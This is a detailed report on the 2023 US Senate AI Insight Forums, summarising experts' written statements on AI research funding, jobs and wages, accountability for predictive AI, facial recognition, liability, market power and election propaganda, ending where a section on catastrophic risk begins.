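Nearly everyone agreed on spending more public money. Doerr and Reif also wanted to make it easier for foreign AI talent to stay in the country. Doerr, like Venkatasubramanian, supported the National AI Research Resource, though he wanted startups and other businesses to have access as well as universities. He noted that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which helps explain why academics could not compete on their own.

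In his closing remarks, Schumer reported that almost all the experts wanted "robust, sustained federal investment". He put the amount at $32 billion or more a year for research outside defense, and attributed the figure to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. The commission's final report, in March 2021, recommended doubling federal non-defense spending on AI research and development every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

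The target predated ChatGPT and was more than two years old when the forums began. Its supporters among the guests included two former leaders of the commission. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had chaired it and attended the first forum. Ylli Bajraktari, its former executive director, attended the second.

The university researchers supported more spending, but none of their published October statements includes the $32 billion figure, and neither do Nelson's or Tegmark's. Reif wrote that he had no precise level to recommend and referred the senators to the commission and to the advisers on the National AI Research Resource. Doerr was the one who asked Congress to adopt the commission's $32 billion target. The roadmap later included the same figure, but that is poor evidence that the researchers influenced the senators.

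A spending total also did not determine what the research should be about. Doerr focused on computing, data, education and regional centers of innovation. Forlizzi wanted studies of how workers and managers use AI, and Tegmark wanted technical safety research. Reif cared as much about how the money was divided as about the amount. He warned that even a large budget would give poor results if it neglected universities, spread the money too thinly, served only national security or ignored effects on society. He also wanted social scientists and ethicists involved in the work. Schumer endorsed both new technology and efforts to limit job loss and bias, but did not suggest how to divide the $32 billion between them.

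## 1 November 2023: economists on AI and jobs

The workforce forum met on the morning of 1 November, eight days after the innovation forum. Five of the 15 participants represented unions, as Miller noted. Three came from universities, three from think tanks, and the other four from Accenture, Indeed, Mastercard and Microsoft. The audience was mostly staff because senators had to vote on a spending package that day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*.

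Schumer opened by citing globalization as a warning. He said it may have increased wealth, but it cost millions of jobs, and Congress was far too slow to help the people who lost them. Both academic economists thought AI could repeat this pattern. Daron Acemoglu of MIT worried mainly about the kind of AI companies were building, while Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia worried mainly about how capable AI might become.

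### How output can rise without wages

Many economists expect wages to follow productivity, the amount a worker produces in an hour. Strain, a professor of practice at Georgetown University who also directs economic policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, defended this view at the forum (Strain 2023). On this view, new technology lets workers produce more per hour, so firms compete harder for them and wages rise. People then spend more, and businesses hire more staff to meet the demand.

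In *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum*, Acemoglu (2023) argued that wages may not rise with productivity when companies use technology for automation, having machines or algorithms do tasks that workers used to do. If ten clerks process 1,000 insurance claims a week and software takes over half of their work, five clerks can process the same number. Output per clerk doubles, but the company has little reason to raise pay because the five displaced clerks need jobs. They also compete for work elsewhere, which holds down pay there too. Acemoglu expected this even if AI automated well-paid office jobs, since accountants and financial analysts would then compete with less-skilled workers.

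A large enough gain in productivity could make up for the loss. If the software made insurance much cheaper, customers would have more to spend, and companies would hire again. But Acemoglu doubted that automation with AI would raise productivity that much. AI can take over only some of the tasks people perform, and people already do some of those well, especially those that need social skills. He therefore expected a modest increase in output, and said that even a large one would not go directly to workers.

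His main evidence was his estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the increase in wage inequality between demographic groups in the United States, more than offshoring or Chinese imports. The estimate covers robots, other machinery and software, mostly from before modern AI. He had less evidence on AI itself. In the late 2010s, workplaces with tasks that AI could automate were among the first to adopt it, and they cut back on hiring at the same time.

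Acemoglu did not want to stop AI. He thought it could make workers more capable, for instance by helping an electrician diagnose a rare fault from the records of similar cases. In that situation, Strain's reasoning about wages could hold. Companies neglected such tools, in Acemoglu's view, because they wanted quick cost savings and because the technology industry measured progress by how closely AI matched people. He suggested four policies:

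- The federal government would fund research on AI that complements workers, especially in education, health care and skilled trades. A new agency, modeled on the National Institutes of Health, might coordinate it.
- Congress would tax labor and machines equally. Acemoglu put the existing burden at 25 to 30 percent for labor and about 5 percent for equipment and computers.
- New laws would clarify who owns data, so that companies invest in good data instead of relying on whatever is free.
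- The federal workplace safety agency would regulate surveillance of workers, and legislation would limit data collection on digital platforms.

The tax proposal was the most concrete. The research proposal depends on officials knowing in advance which tools will help workers and which will replace them, and Acemoglu conceded that it is hard to steer AI "in the abstract". A week later he also made his case in public, at an ordinary hearing of the Senate homeland security committee (Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Testimony*).

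### Korinek's three scenarios

For decades, economists had told workers to get more education, because new technology favored the educated. Korinek thought AI might reverse that pattern, since it automates mental work and affects jobs such as programming first. He said the computing power used to train leading systems had quadrupled every year, and that better algorithms raised the effective growth to about tenfold a year. He expected this growth to continue for at least several years.

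Skeptics replied that the economy had always created new jobs. Strain noted that 60 percent of the jobs people held in 2018 had not existed in 1940. Korinek agreed about the past but thought the pattern could end, because every new job combines abilities people already have, and machines with all of those abilities could do the new jobs too. If the machines were also cheaper than people, wages for mental work would fall toward the cost of running the AI. Some jobs would survive because customers prefer a person or because society wants people to stay in control, but Korinek doubted there would be enough to maintain current wages.

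He asked the Senate to prepare for three scenarios:

| Scenario | Effect on work | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Historical: AI resembles steam or electricity | AI automates some tasks and creates others | Education, and rules against excessive surveillance and dehumanizing conditions |
| Baseline: AGI in 20 years | Machines match people at all work tasks, and growth accelerates | New ways to share income that do not depend on work |
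| Aggressive: AGI within 5 years | AI displaces office workers first, while robots catch up | The same reforms, much sooner |

Korinek gave each scenario a probability of at least 10 percent and said he was highly uncertain. Those minimums add up to only 30 percent, so the historical scenario could still be by far the most likely. As with insurance, his argument is that a one-in-ten chance of mass impoverishment justifies some preparation. *Patrick Gaspard’s Statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (Gaspard, 2023) makes a similar argument. Gaspard, who led the left-leaning Center for American Progress, allowed that AI developers' predictions about jobs might be "marketing hype" but wanted the country to prepare in case they came true.

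The best policy depends on the scenario. A large universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, might be essential after AGI, but in the historical scenario it would waste money because existing programs target need better and cost less. Korinek proposed a "seed UBI", a token payment that would put the system in place and grow automatically if AI displaced workers on a large scale. The government could also use the system in a recession or natural disaster.

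Korinek asked for a commission of AI experts and economists to test the safety net against each scenario and study how to raise revenue if wages, and therefore taxes on wages, shrank. He wanted the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services to write a plan within 12 months covering eligibility, payment and funding. Benefits would adjust to productivity growth and the pace of automation, but Korinek did not say how much change would trigger an increase. People would be left without income if the trigger were too slow, while an overly sensitive one would introduce a costly program that nobody needed. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek broadened the agenda to eight challenges, beginning with inequality.

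Acemoglu and Korinek agreed that government should steer AI toward shared prosperity. But Acemoglu considered the industry's focus on AGI part of the problem and was wary of relying mainly on redistribution, while Korinek thought redistribution might become unavoidable.

### Griffiths on training

In *Written Statement*, José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University, divided the people who need training into experts who build AI, workers who use it, and the general public. She wrote that many users would not need a four-year degree, but that everyone should learn the basics of AI from kindergarten through college. She also wanted accreditors to let skilled practitioners teach without the usual qualifications, because schools were short of teachers.

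Griffiths, who had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, revived its proposal for a digital services academy. It would resemble the military academies, but without military training, and supply the government with 200 to 400 graduates a year. Griffiths, an immigrant from Britain, also asked Congress to let international students stay and work after graduating, subject to security checks.

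Her plan was practical, though it would also bring students and money to universities like hers. It fits Korinek's historical scenario well. She wrote that nobody should lose a job when "all that is needed" is a commitment to retrain current workers. This assumes that other work will be available to them, which is not the case in the AGI scenarios.

### Unions, employers and control at work

The unions were concerned with who decides how AI is introduced in a workplace. UNITE HERE, the hotel workers' union, shared Jodi Forlizzi's complaint about room-assignment software, which had made one housekeeper with 11 rooms to clean alternate between two floors four times. UNITE HERE (2023) wanted such software to make suggestions that workers could override. Contracts covering over half of its members already required employers to negotiate over new technology, though the union sometimes had to strike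 or threaten to strike before employers agreed. The union asked Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier for workers to unionize.

The Communications Workers of America presented a survey of nearly 3,000 of its call center members, which it conducted with researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities. According to Salaam's *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, most reported that automated feedback on their calls made their stress worse. Tools that helped them find information or learn were associated with higher job satisfaction. The survey measured workers' opinions, not their pay, but it supports Acemoglu's view that the design of AI matters as well as the amount.

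Accenture (2023), a consulting firm that sells AI services, also used call centers as an example. It divided most of the job into 13 tasks, of which AI could fully automate four and help with five, while people would still mostly do the other four. It also identified five new tasks. Its answer to whether machines would take all our jobs was "a resounding no". Accenture praised software that summarizes calls because agents could move on to the next customer sooner. The union could agree about how much time this saves but disagree about who should get it, since some of its contracts guarantee agents time between calls.

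Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, spoke for nearly 225,000 members of National Nurses United. She described a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, that hundreds of hospitals had adopted. In a test by outside researchers, it missed 67 percent of cases. Castillo also cited four deaths in the veterans' health system, but these involved errors in electronic health records and are weaker evidence about AI. She wanted employers to prove that a system was safe for a particular group of patients before using it. She also wanted nurses to have a legal right to override the system and to bargain over whether the hospital used it. In 2026 California's legislature passed a bill to keep the final decision with nurses, according to National Nurses United.

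Employers also supported human oversight, but no company proposed a worker veto in its statement. Hyams (2023), who ran the job site Indeed, was the most worried of the executives. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he feared bias in hiring even more than job losses, and asked for informed human oversight of important decisions and a single standard for governing AI. Mastercard's Michael Fraccaro described using AI to match employees to openings that suit their skills and ambitions, which few unions would oppose.

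The HR Policy Association, an employers' group whose members include Mastercard, Accenture and Microsoft, reported Fraccaro's remarks. It said the senators were more interested in opportunities than in job losses. But Schumer accepted the need for something like trade adjustment assistance, the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), he listed three lessons: guardrails against displacement, money for technical education, and immigration of skilled workers. The last two were close to Griffiths's requests. He did not mention AGI, though the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later encouraged work on long-term displacement by general-purpose AI.

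### Disputes of fact and of value

Robert Atkinson, who led the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, told the senators in *AI and the Workforce* (2023) not to expect "drastic structural changes". He disagreed with much of what he heard, and the next day he published ten objections in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023).

Atkinson denied that technology had caused inequality. He pointed out that inequality fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity grew fastest, and rose after 1980, when productivity grew less than half as fast. Acemoglu explained the same history by arguing that postwar technology came with new tasks and training for workers, while later technology mostly replaced workers. Strain shared much of Atkinson's optimism, but he thought computers and robots were the main reason that middle-wage jobs had shrunk to about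 a quarter of all jobs. He stressed that most of the households leaving the middle had moved up.

Both Atkinson and Acemoglu found recent productivity growth disappointing. Atkinson blamed too little investment in automation, and Acemoglu blamed the wrong kind of technology. Economists could test these explanations by comparing firms that use AI to replace workers and firms that use it to assist them.

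The dispute over whether the tax system favors machines is partly a misunderstanding. Atkinson pointed out that companies can deduct wages immediately but must spread deductions for machinery over several years. These deduction rules are only one part of the tax burden. Acemoglu's figures are the better guide because they combine what firms, workers and owners of capital pay.

Strain and Korinek also disagreed about the value of work. Strain's guiding principle for policy was "Work is good." Korinek called work a means to an end and hoped that people freed from it could find new sources of meaning. Even if they agreed on a forecast for AGI, they could still disagree on whether government should protect jobs or incomes.

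Atkinson's last objection mixed fact and value. He rejected the idea that AI should complement workers rather than eliminate jobs, arguing that by that standard the country would still have elevator operators. Economists can study whether automation raises average wages, but how much loss a displaced worker should bear so that everyone else can have cheaper goods is a value judgment.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

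In 2023, Indeed's economists found that generative AI could handle at least half the required skills in nearly two-thirds of jobs. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported about the same share, and Hyams said there was no job for which AI could perform every skill. This supports his 2023 prediction that AI would fully replace few jobs, but it is weak evidence that workers are safe. As in the example of the insurance clerks, a company can cut staff after automating only half of a job, and Hyams said that AI could still replace workers. The study also measures what AI can do rather than how employers have used it, and AI has improved considerably since.

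Senators were still seeking better data in July 2026, when a subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, according to *Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers* (2026). Sen. Banks' office said the bill would add questions about AI to major federal labor surveys and create a research hub. Such surveys could help test Acemoglu's claim about wages and Strain's about unemployment, especially if they recorded whether employers used AI to assist workers or replace them. Korinek's aggressive scenario can't be ruled out yet, because its five-year period ends in November 2028.

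## November 2023: researchers on faulty, opaque and unaccountable AI

The fourth forum met on the afternoon of 1 November, after that day's workforce forum, and covered AI in lending, hiring, medicine, criminal justice and other areas where it affects important decisions. Forums on elections and on privacy and liability followed a week later, and the forum on transparency and copyright met on 29 November. Six university researchers took part in these four sessions, along with Zachary Lipton, one of the borderline cases. Most of them wrote about products that hospitals, courts and employers were already using.

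### Products that may not work for anyone

In *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, Narayanan (2023) distinguished predictive AI from generative AI such as ChatGPT. Predictive AI estimates what will happen to a particular person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems use fairly simple statistics. Narayanan thought they would always make many errors, because the outcome depends on facts that nobody can know when the prediction is made. For example, a reliable borrower may lose a job a year after the bank approves the loan. Translation software doesn't have this problem, since people largely agree on what a sentence means.

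His main example was the sepsis warning tool that Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United had criticized that morning. Its maker, the health records software company Epic, originally put the tool's accuracy at 76 to 83 percent, but an independent evaluation found 63 percent. Accuracy here means the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Tools that predict crime reach about 70 percent, but so does a formula that uses only a defendant's age and number of prior arrests.

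Hiring software may be worse. Narayanan told Miller that some products, such as automated video analysis of job candidates, do not seem to work at all. He asked, "do they work for anyone?", whereas critics usually ask whether a product works equally well for different groups. In his written statement, he said he could find no peer-reviewed validation of any automated hiring tool. Two leading products had gone through bias audits, but the auditors had not examined whether the products worked.

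A lack of published validation does not prove that a product fails, but Julia Stoyanovich of New York University cited more direct evidence in *Statement of Julia Stoyanovich* (Stoyanovich, 2023). An audit of hiring software that predicts personality found that a candidate's result could change when the same résumé was submitted as plain text instead of a PDF. Personality does not depend on file format, so when the results differ, at least one must be wrong.

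Narayanan made four main recommendations:

- Federal agencies should publish complete lists of the automated systems they use to make decisions. A 2020 executive order already required such lists, but few agencies had complied properly. Regulators could ask for similar disclosure from companies.
- Policymakers should set standards for measuring how well a product works, and outside auditors should keep checking it after its release. For especially consequential decisions, the government should consider a minimum level of performance.
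- People should be able to get an explanation of a decision and contest it. Lenders already have to give reasons when they refuse credit.
- Agencies should demand evidence before they buy AI, with help from a central pool of experts.

He thought existing agencies could do all of this, because they know their own industries. Eight days earlier Max Tegmark had asked for a central federal authority, but mainly to oversee general-purpose AI, so the two proposals could coexist.

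The minimum performance standard is the boldest of these ideas, and Narayanan left each sector to set the numbers. One reasonable test would be whether a product beats a simple formula like the one for predicting crime. A regulator would also need to know how well people decide without the product. A sepsis tool that ranks patients correctly 63 percent of the time may still be useful if tired doctors do worse, but Narayanan gave no figures for that comparison.

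A product can also pass an accuracy test and still do harm. Hospitals used a tool from the health company Optum to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it ranked them below equally ill white patients. Optum replied that the tool predicted costs accurately, as designed. Harrison (2023), the racial equity consultant, argued that high-impact AI must be judged by its consequences for individuals and communities, a standard the Optum tool would fail. Narayanan wanted audits of both accuracy and consequences, since a tool can treat every group equally and still be useless.

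### Disclosure, auditing and consent

Stoyanovich considered most AI systems high-impact, so she wanted disclosure to be the norm. Companies and government bodies would have to tell people when AI helps make a decision about them, what the system is meant to achieve, and how anyone knows whether it does. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, made a related point at the transparency forum. In Brookings' *Making AI more explainable to protect the public*, she stressed that people need to understand when AI affects their chances of getting a mortgage, a college place or a job.

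Stoyanovich had already seen disclosure fail in New York City. She had served on a city task force on automated decisions, and years later the city had still named only a few of its systems. She blamed this partly on the lack of an independent body to enforce its promise to disclose them. The city's Local Law 144 requires a limited bias audit and makes employers tell applicants that software will screen them, but no one has to explain why the software rejected an applicant or whether it works.

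Technically complete disclosure can also be useless in practice. New York uses random numbers to decide which children get priority at popular middle schools. After parents complained, the city published each child's number as a string of 32 letters and digits in hexadecimal, a counting system with 16 digits instead of ten. Stoyanovich's son had a number starting with "a5", which is 165 out of a possible 256, or roughly the 65th percentile. The city could have given the family that percentile instead.

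Stoyanovich also wanted companies to pay for independent research through a "high-impact AI tax", similar to a carbon tax. She called the $10 million that four AI companies had promised for outside safety research negligible compared with their value. Universities like hers would receive much of the tax revenue, which gave her a conflict of interest, but companies funding research on their own products would have a more serious one.

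Surya Mattu, a data journalist who runs Princeton's Digital Witness Lab, focused more on what outsiders can find out. Mattu (2023) described investigations that used a web browser's developer tools, which show what information a page sends and where. He and his colleagues found that a third of top hospitals' websites sent patient data to Facebook. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, should have prevented this, but nobody had noticed. He concluded that privacy rules do little without continued independent monitoring.

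Researchers can learn much less about an AI system from a browser, because the company runs the model on its own servers. Mattu therefore proposed an "inspectability API", a standard way for people to export their data from a service and share it with researchers or journalists. Companies would also have to disclose when AI makes a decision about a user, and what data they train on, so that writers and artists could find out whether a company was using their work without consent. He acknowledged that the design needed more research. For example, people who export their own messages may also hand over other people's.

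Mattu told Miller he wished the forum had spent more time on consent, and noted that the United States had no comprehensive privacy law. A week later, participants in the sixth forum broadly agreed that the country needed one. Samir Jain, speaking for the Center for Democracy and Technology, called privacy legislation the most important step Congress could take to protect people's privacy from AI (*Statement of Samir Jain*, 2023).

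Castro (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on “Privacy and Liability”*, also supported a federal privacy law, but not one specific to AI. Castro, a vice president of ITIF, saw the alarm about AI as part of a "technology panic cycle", in which critics exaggerate the dangers of a new technology and the public relaxes when most of the harms do not appear. But he also wrote that concern fades partly because courts clarify the law and businesses respond to complaints, so some past fears may have come to nothing because people acted on them. Mattu's hospital example suggests that the general privacy law Castro wanted would need active monitoring.

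### Clearview AI and facial recognition

Narayanan objected mainly to AI that fails, but critics of facial recognition were at least as worried about AI that succeeds. Clearview AI's product searches a huge collection of photographs for a person's face, and its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, was the most controversial guest at the fourth forum. Ton-That (2023) wrote that police and government agencies used the product to investigate crimes after the fact, not to identify people in real time. According to Biometric Update's *AI Insight Forum draws flak with Clearview invitation*, he also credited it with helping Ukraine, rescuing exploited children and freeing wrongly convicted prisoners, and compared criticism of AI with early fears of the typewriter and the automobile.

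A labor leader replied at the forum that others had used facial recognition to watch workers and identify protesters, Miller reported. On 20 November Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Ton-That about the company's mass collection of biometric data and argued that Americans should not have to give up privacy for public safety (Markey, 2023). Successful investigations show that the tool can be useful, but they do not settle whether the company should have collected the photographs or who should be able to search them.

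Cynthia Rudin of Duke University returned to the subject at the seventh forum, warning in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright* that widespread facial recognition would endanger protected witnesses and people entering a mosque or an abortion clinic. People cannot replace their faces if their biometric data leaks. She accepted some uses, including criminal investigations and border control, but wanted anyone with access to such data to have a government certificate. She also wrote that Clearview's use of scraped photographs had helped to keep people out of Madison Square Garden. She gave no source for this claim, which does not match Ton-That's description of his customers.

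Castro did not want a ban either, but he wanted NIST to help set accuracy requirements for facial recognition that the government buys, with error rates by age, race and gender. His proposal is close to Narayanan's minimum performance standard, although Castro's organization generally opposed new rules for AI.

### Rudin's rule against unnecessary black boxes

People cannot follow how a black-box model reaches its results, either because the model is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin proposed that nobody should use one for a decision that deeply affects a person's life "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed for this task." An interpretable model is one that people can understand directly. The rule would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many medical decisions.

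Rudin argued that the usual objection to simple models, that they are less accurate, is untrue for tabular data (information that fits in a spreadsheet) when the outcome is uncertain. Her laboratory and a group of neurologists developed a score for predicting seizures in critically ill patients. Doctors add up points for features they see in brain recordings, and a small table converts the total into a risk. Rudin wrote that no black box trained on the same patient data could do better. In 2018 the organizers of a competition on predicting loan defaults told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they did not think an accurate simple model was possible. By 2022 researchers had built a simple model that fitted on an index card and matched the accuracy of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

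Her mathematical explanation is that when chance strongly affects an outcome, many different models predict it about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. If a computer can find that simple model, there is no benefit to using a more complex one.

Bail is one example of how the rule could work. Suppose a county wants to buy a black-box tool that ranks defendants by risk with 70 percent accuracy. Someone would first have to build the best simple model they could from the same records, perhaps a scorecard with points for youth and for each prior arrest. They would then test both tools on defendants whose records had not been used to build either one. The county could use the black box if the scorecard reached only 65 percent, but not if it also reached 70 percent. Narayanan's two-variable formula suggests that the scorecard would often be accurate enough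 to rule out the black box. With the scorecard, a defendant could see that someone else's arrest was on their record and had added two points to their score.

Rudin did not specify who would have to look for the simple model, how hard they would have to try, or how close its accuracy would have to be to count as equal. These details matter because the company selling the black box has little reason to find a good alternative. The rule would work better if a public body ran the comparison. Rudin suggested that NIST, which already tests facial recognition, also test other high-stakes systems. She cited DNA software that New York City's medical examiner stopped using after a judge ordered the office to disclose the code and experts raised doubts about its accuracy.

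A harder problem is that equally accurate interpretable models may not exist for language or images. Rudin wrote that vision, speech and language benefit from very complex models. For images, she offered a partial answer called ProtoPNet, which identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of typical examples, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the scores. A radiologist could check a similar comparison in a medical scan. She offered nothing comparable for language, so her rule would have little effect on chatbots.

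This gap could also weaken the rule where it should work. An employer could give a language model the full text of a résumé instead of putting the candidate's experience in a table, and then argue that no interpretable model can read text as well. Narayanan's point about unpredictability would still apply, since reading a résumé well does not make the candidate's job performance predictable. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, a 2025 paper, argues more broadly that many policy tools were designed for predictive AI and that generative AI's flexibility calls for different ones. In August 2026 Rudin was still arguing against black boxes, in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*.

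Mike Capps, co-founder of the AI company Howso, supported her at the seventh forum. He complained that developers can only train a black box on ever more data and hope that it improves. Among the other researchers, Lipton had come closest to a counterargument, three weeks earlier. Like Rudin, he distrusted popular methods, such as LIME and SHAP, that estimate which inputs mattered after a black box has given its answer, and he noted that these methods often contradict one another. But he concluded that policy should specify outcomes rather than mandate particular kinds of technology, as Rudin's rule would. Narayanan thought regulators could learn much of what they needed by examining how a company built a system and how the system behaves, without studying its internal workings. In its roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group left it to Senate committees to explore "if and when" to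 require explanations.

Rudin also opposed training AI on copyrighted material without permission. Companies often defended the practice as fair use, an exception in copyright law, and said they needed huge amounts of data. Rudin told Miller that this was not necessarily true and that "they just don't know how to do it." She named no method in her statement, so her claim was more a research challenge than evidence that companies could already manage with less data.

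### Lipton and Castro on who should be liable

More broadly, Lipton warned of a "curse of generality". In his view, a law that tells every developer to make AI safe and fair resembles a law that tells people to be good. It will either mean very little or impose requirements that make no sense in some industries. He also criticized precise rules about the wrong details. Biden's executive order defined the models it covered partly by their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but Lipton thought a model a tenth of the size might soon do equally well. He called "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, more a "vibe" than a defined practice.

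Stoyanovich's statement contains a good reply to Lipton's argument, which is stronger against a single technical test than against a general duty to provide evidence. She wrote that the basic questions, whether a system works and how anyone knows, are the same for a simple scoring tool and for generative AI. Congress could therefore require every developer of high-impact AI to answer them, and let agencies choose the tests for medicine or lending.

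Lipton compared liability for two medical chatbots. The first diagnoses a patient and orders treatment with no doctor involved, so he thought the companies that develop and deploy it should bear all the liability. The second suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor, who makes the decision. Lipton found it hard to distinguish this from a doctor searching Google, and courts seldom blame Google for malpractice. He wanted liability to depend on how much control the human keeps. His own company, Abridge, produced draft notes for doctors to review, so it stood to benefit from this principle.

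The principle assumes that the human really checks the machine. Narayanan described an AI tool that Toronto used to predict when its beaches were safe for swimming. Officials were supposed to use their own judgment too, but they never questioned the tool's advice, and the water was unsafe on most of the days the tool rated it safe. If courts treated those officials as fully in control, the developer could sell a faulty product and leave its customers with the blame.

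Castro wanted liability to fall mainly on operators, the businesses that deploy AI, because they know how they are using it. The developer of a language model cannot foresee every use, from customer service to medicine. But an operator may be unable to find a flaw inside a model it rents from someone else. Samir Jain told Miller that most participants thought legal responsibility should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. That could be the developer in one case and a hospital in another.

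They disagreed more sharply about Section 230, the liability shield for websites. Castro wanted Congress to extend similar protection to services that generate answers from other people's information, because he saw little difference between such answers and search results. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, argued that generative AI creates new content and should not have this protection. Arnold (2023) expected existing liability law to handle other questions well in some respects and to face unusual difficulties in others.

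### Sitaraman on market power

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argued in *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman* (2023) that the public debate neglected who owns the infrastructure. He divided the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominated important parts of chip production, three dominated the cloud, and some companies operated in several layers. A startup that sells a legal assistant, for example, may rent its model from a company that offers a rival assistant. That company could charge the startup more, copy its product or cut off its access.

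Sitaraman compared cloud computing and models with electricity, which many other businesses need and which is very expensive to start supplying. Congress had long regulated railroads, telephone companies and power companies as utilities, and he suggested several of the same tools:

- Structural separation would stop a cloud company from also owning businesses in the layers above it.
- Nondiscrimination rules would make cloud companies, and possibly model developers, offer every customer the same terms and public prices.
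- Interoperability rules would make it easier to change cloud provider, in the way that people can keep their phone number when they change carrier.
- Licensing could keep unsafe models off the market and make providers check who their customers are.
- A public cloud would give government and researchers computing power without dependence on the dominant firms.

These tools can work against each other. Sitaraman wanted more competition, but licenses make it harder for new companies to enter a market. He acknowledged trade-offs and advised Congress to design the tools together. The comparison with electricity is also questionable for models, because anyone can copy an open-weight model for free, unlike a power station. Mark Surman, the head of Mozilla, defended open models at the same forum. Open models could reduce the market power of the leading developers, though a startup would still need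 chips and cloud services to run them.

Castro did not discuss market structure in his statement, but he and Sitaraman had opposite instincts about regulation. Castro mostly worried that new rules would stop companies from innovating, while Sitaraman thought dominant companies could keep others from innovating. If operators bear most of the liability, as Castro wanted, small companies may have to pay for faults in models that only a few large suppliers can fix.

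### Stamos on elections

Alex Stamos of Stanford had been Facebook's chief security officer during the 2016 election, when Russian operatives used social media to influence American voters. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Stamos (2023) argued that AI had made such campaigns much cheaper. Producing 100,000 pieces of English-language propaganda once took a team of 20 to 40 people in Russia or China, and he thought one person could now do it with free tools. In an experiment, he and his colleagues found that a language model could write highly persuasive propaganda articles, especially if a person lightly edited them.

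Castro pointed out that fakery is older than AI. A famous portrait of Abraham Lincoln puts his head on the body of John C. Calhoun, a defender of slavery. Stamos agreed that propaganda was centuries old, but his argument was about cost and volume. His experiment is good evidence that AI can write convincing articles, but weaker evidence about their effect on elections, because voters see many competing messages and may never come across a particular article. Stamos warned against exaggerating the danger or using it to justify restricting basic AI research.

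Damon Hewitt, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told Miller about two activists who made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, largely to Black Americans. The calls falsely warned that voting by mail would expose people to the police and debt collectors. Hewitt said AI could have helped the callers target voters more precisely and imitate his own voice. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that a bad actor was responsible for such acts and that existing laws still applied. In *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston* (2023), she also asked lawmakers to consider the effects of regulation itself. The robocall case gives both of them some support, since the victims won in court under existing law, but only after the calls had gone out.

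Participants also disagreed about watermarks, hidden or visible marks that identify AI-generated content. Stamos feared that watermarks would lead people to trust unmarked fakes more, which anyone can make with open-source tools. He preferred to start with provenance, a record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Rudin reached a similar conclusion three weeks later, and wanted to require phone companies and social media platforms to give the source of what they deliver. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League pointed out that Adobe had sold AI images of the war in Gaza with correct labels, but the labels could not prevent all the harm once the images spread online.

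Stamos went further and asked Congress to ban generative AI from regulated political ads. Huddleston had worried that even automatic captions might trigger a requirement to label a video, and under Stamos's wording they might make the video illegal. A bill by Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, avoided most of this problem by banning only "materially deceptive" AI content about federal candidates.

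He also wanted a law requiring large platforms to let outside researchers study public posts, because Twitter had canceled the agreements that gave universities access to its data. He proposed another law against "jawboning", in which officials press platforms to remove legal posts by Americans. The same law would explicitly allow law enforcement to share evidence of foreign influence campaigns with the platforms. He thought that without clear limits, efforts to stop foreign interference could turn into political pressure on Americans' speech.

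## 6 December 2023: what the researchers argued about catastrophic risk

The eighth forum began at 10:30 a.m. on 6 December. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, Schumer told the Senate that it would cover the long-term risks of AI and ways to guard against doomsday scenarios. The Senate AI Working Group's published appendix lists 17 participants, including five university researchers: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Alexander Titus, Renée Cummings and Huey-Meei Chang. The U.S. Senate page of statements lists only 15 names. It omits Chang and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, although Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) had named Ballantyne as a guest the day before the forum.

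The participants had an hour for risks and an hour for solutions. Schumer opened by asking them whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen or could surpass the smartest humans, and how advanced AI systems would interact as people supervised them less. He also asked how many breakthroughs separated ChatGPT from super-intelligent AI, and whether other countries would slow the development of AGI if the United States did. He said the goal was not to cause panic, and asked everyone to stop comparing AI with electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. Bengio and Russell had already compared it with uranium and nuclear power in the statements they submitted.

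Schumer told reporters that the panelists took a calmer approach than many AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. But in the panelists' written statements, Russell warned of human extinction and Bengio of a danger to all of humanity. None of the five researchers' statements included a p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

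### How people could lose control

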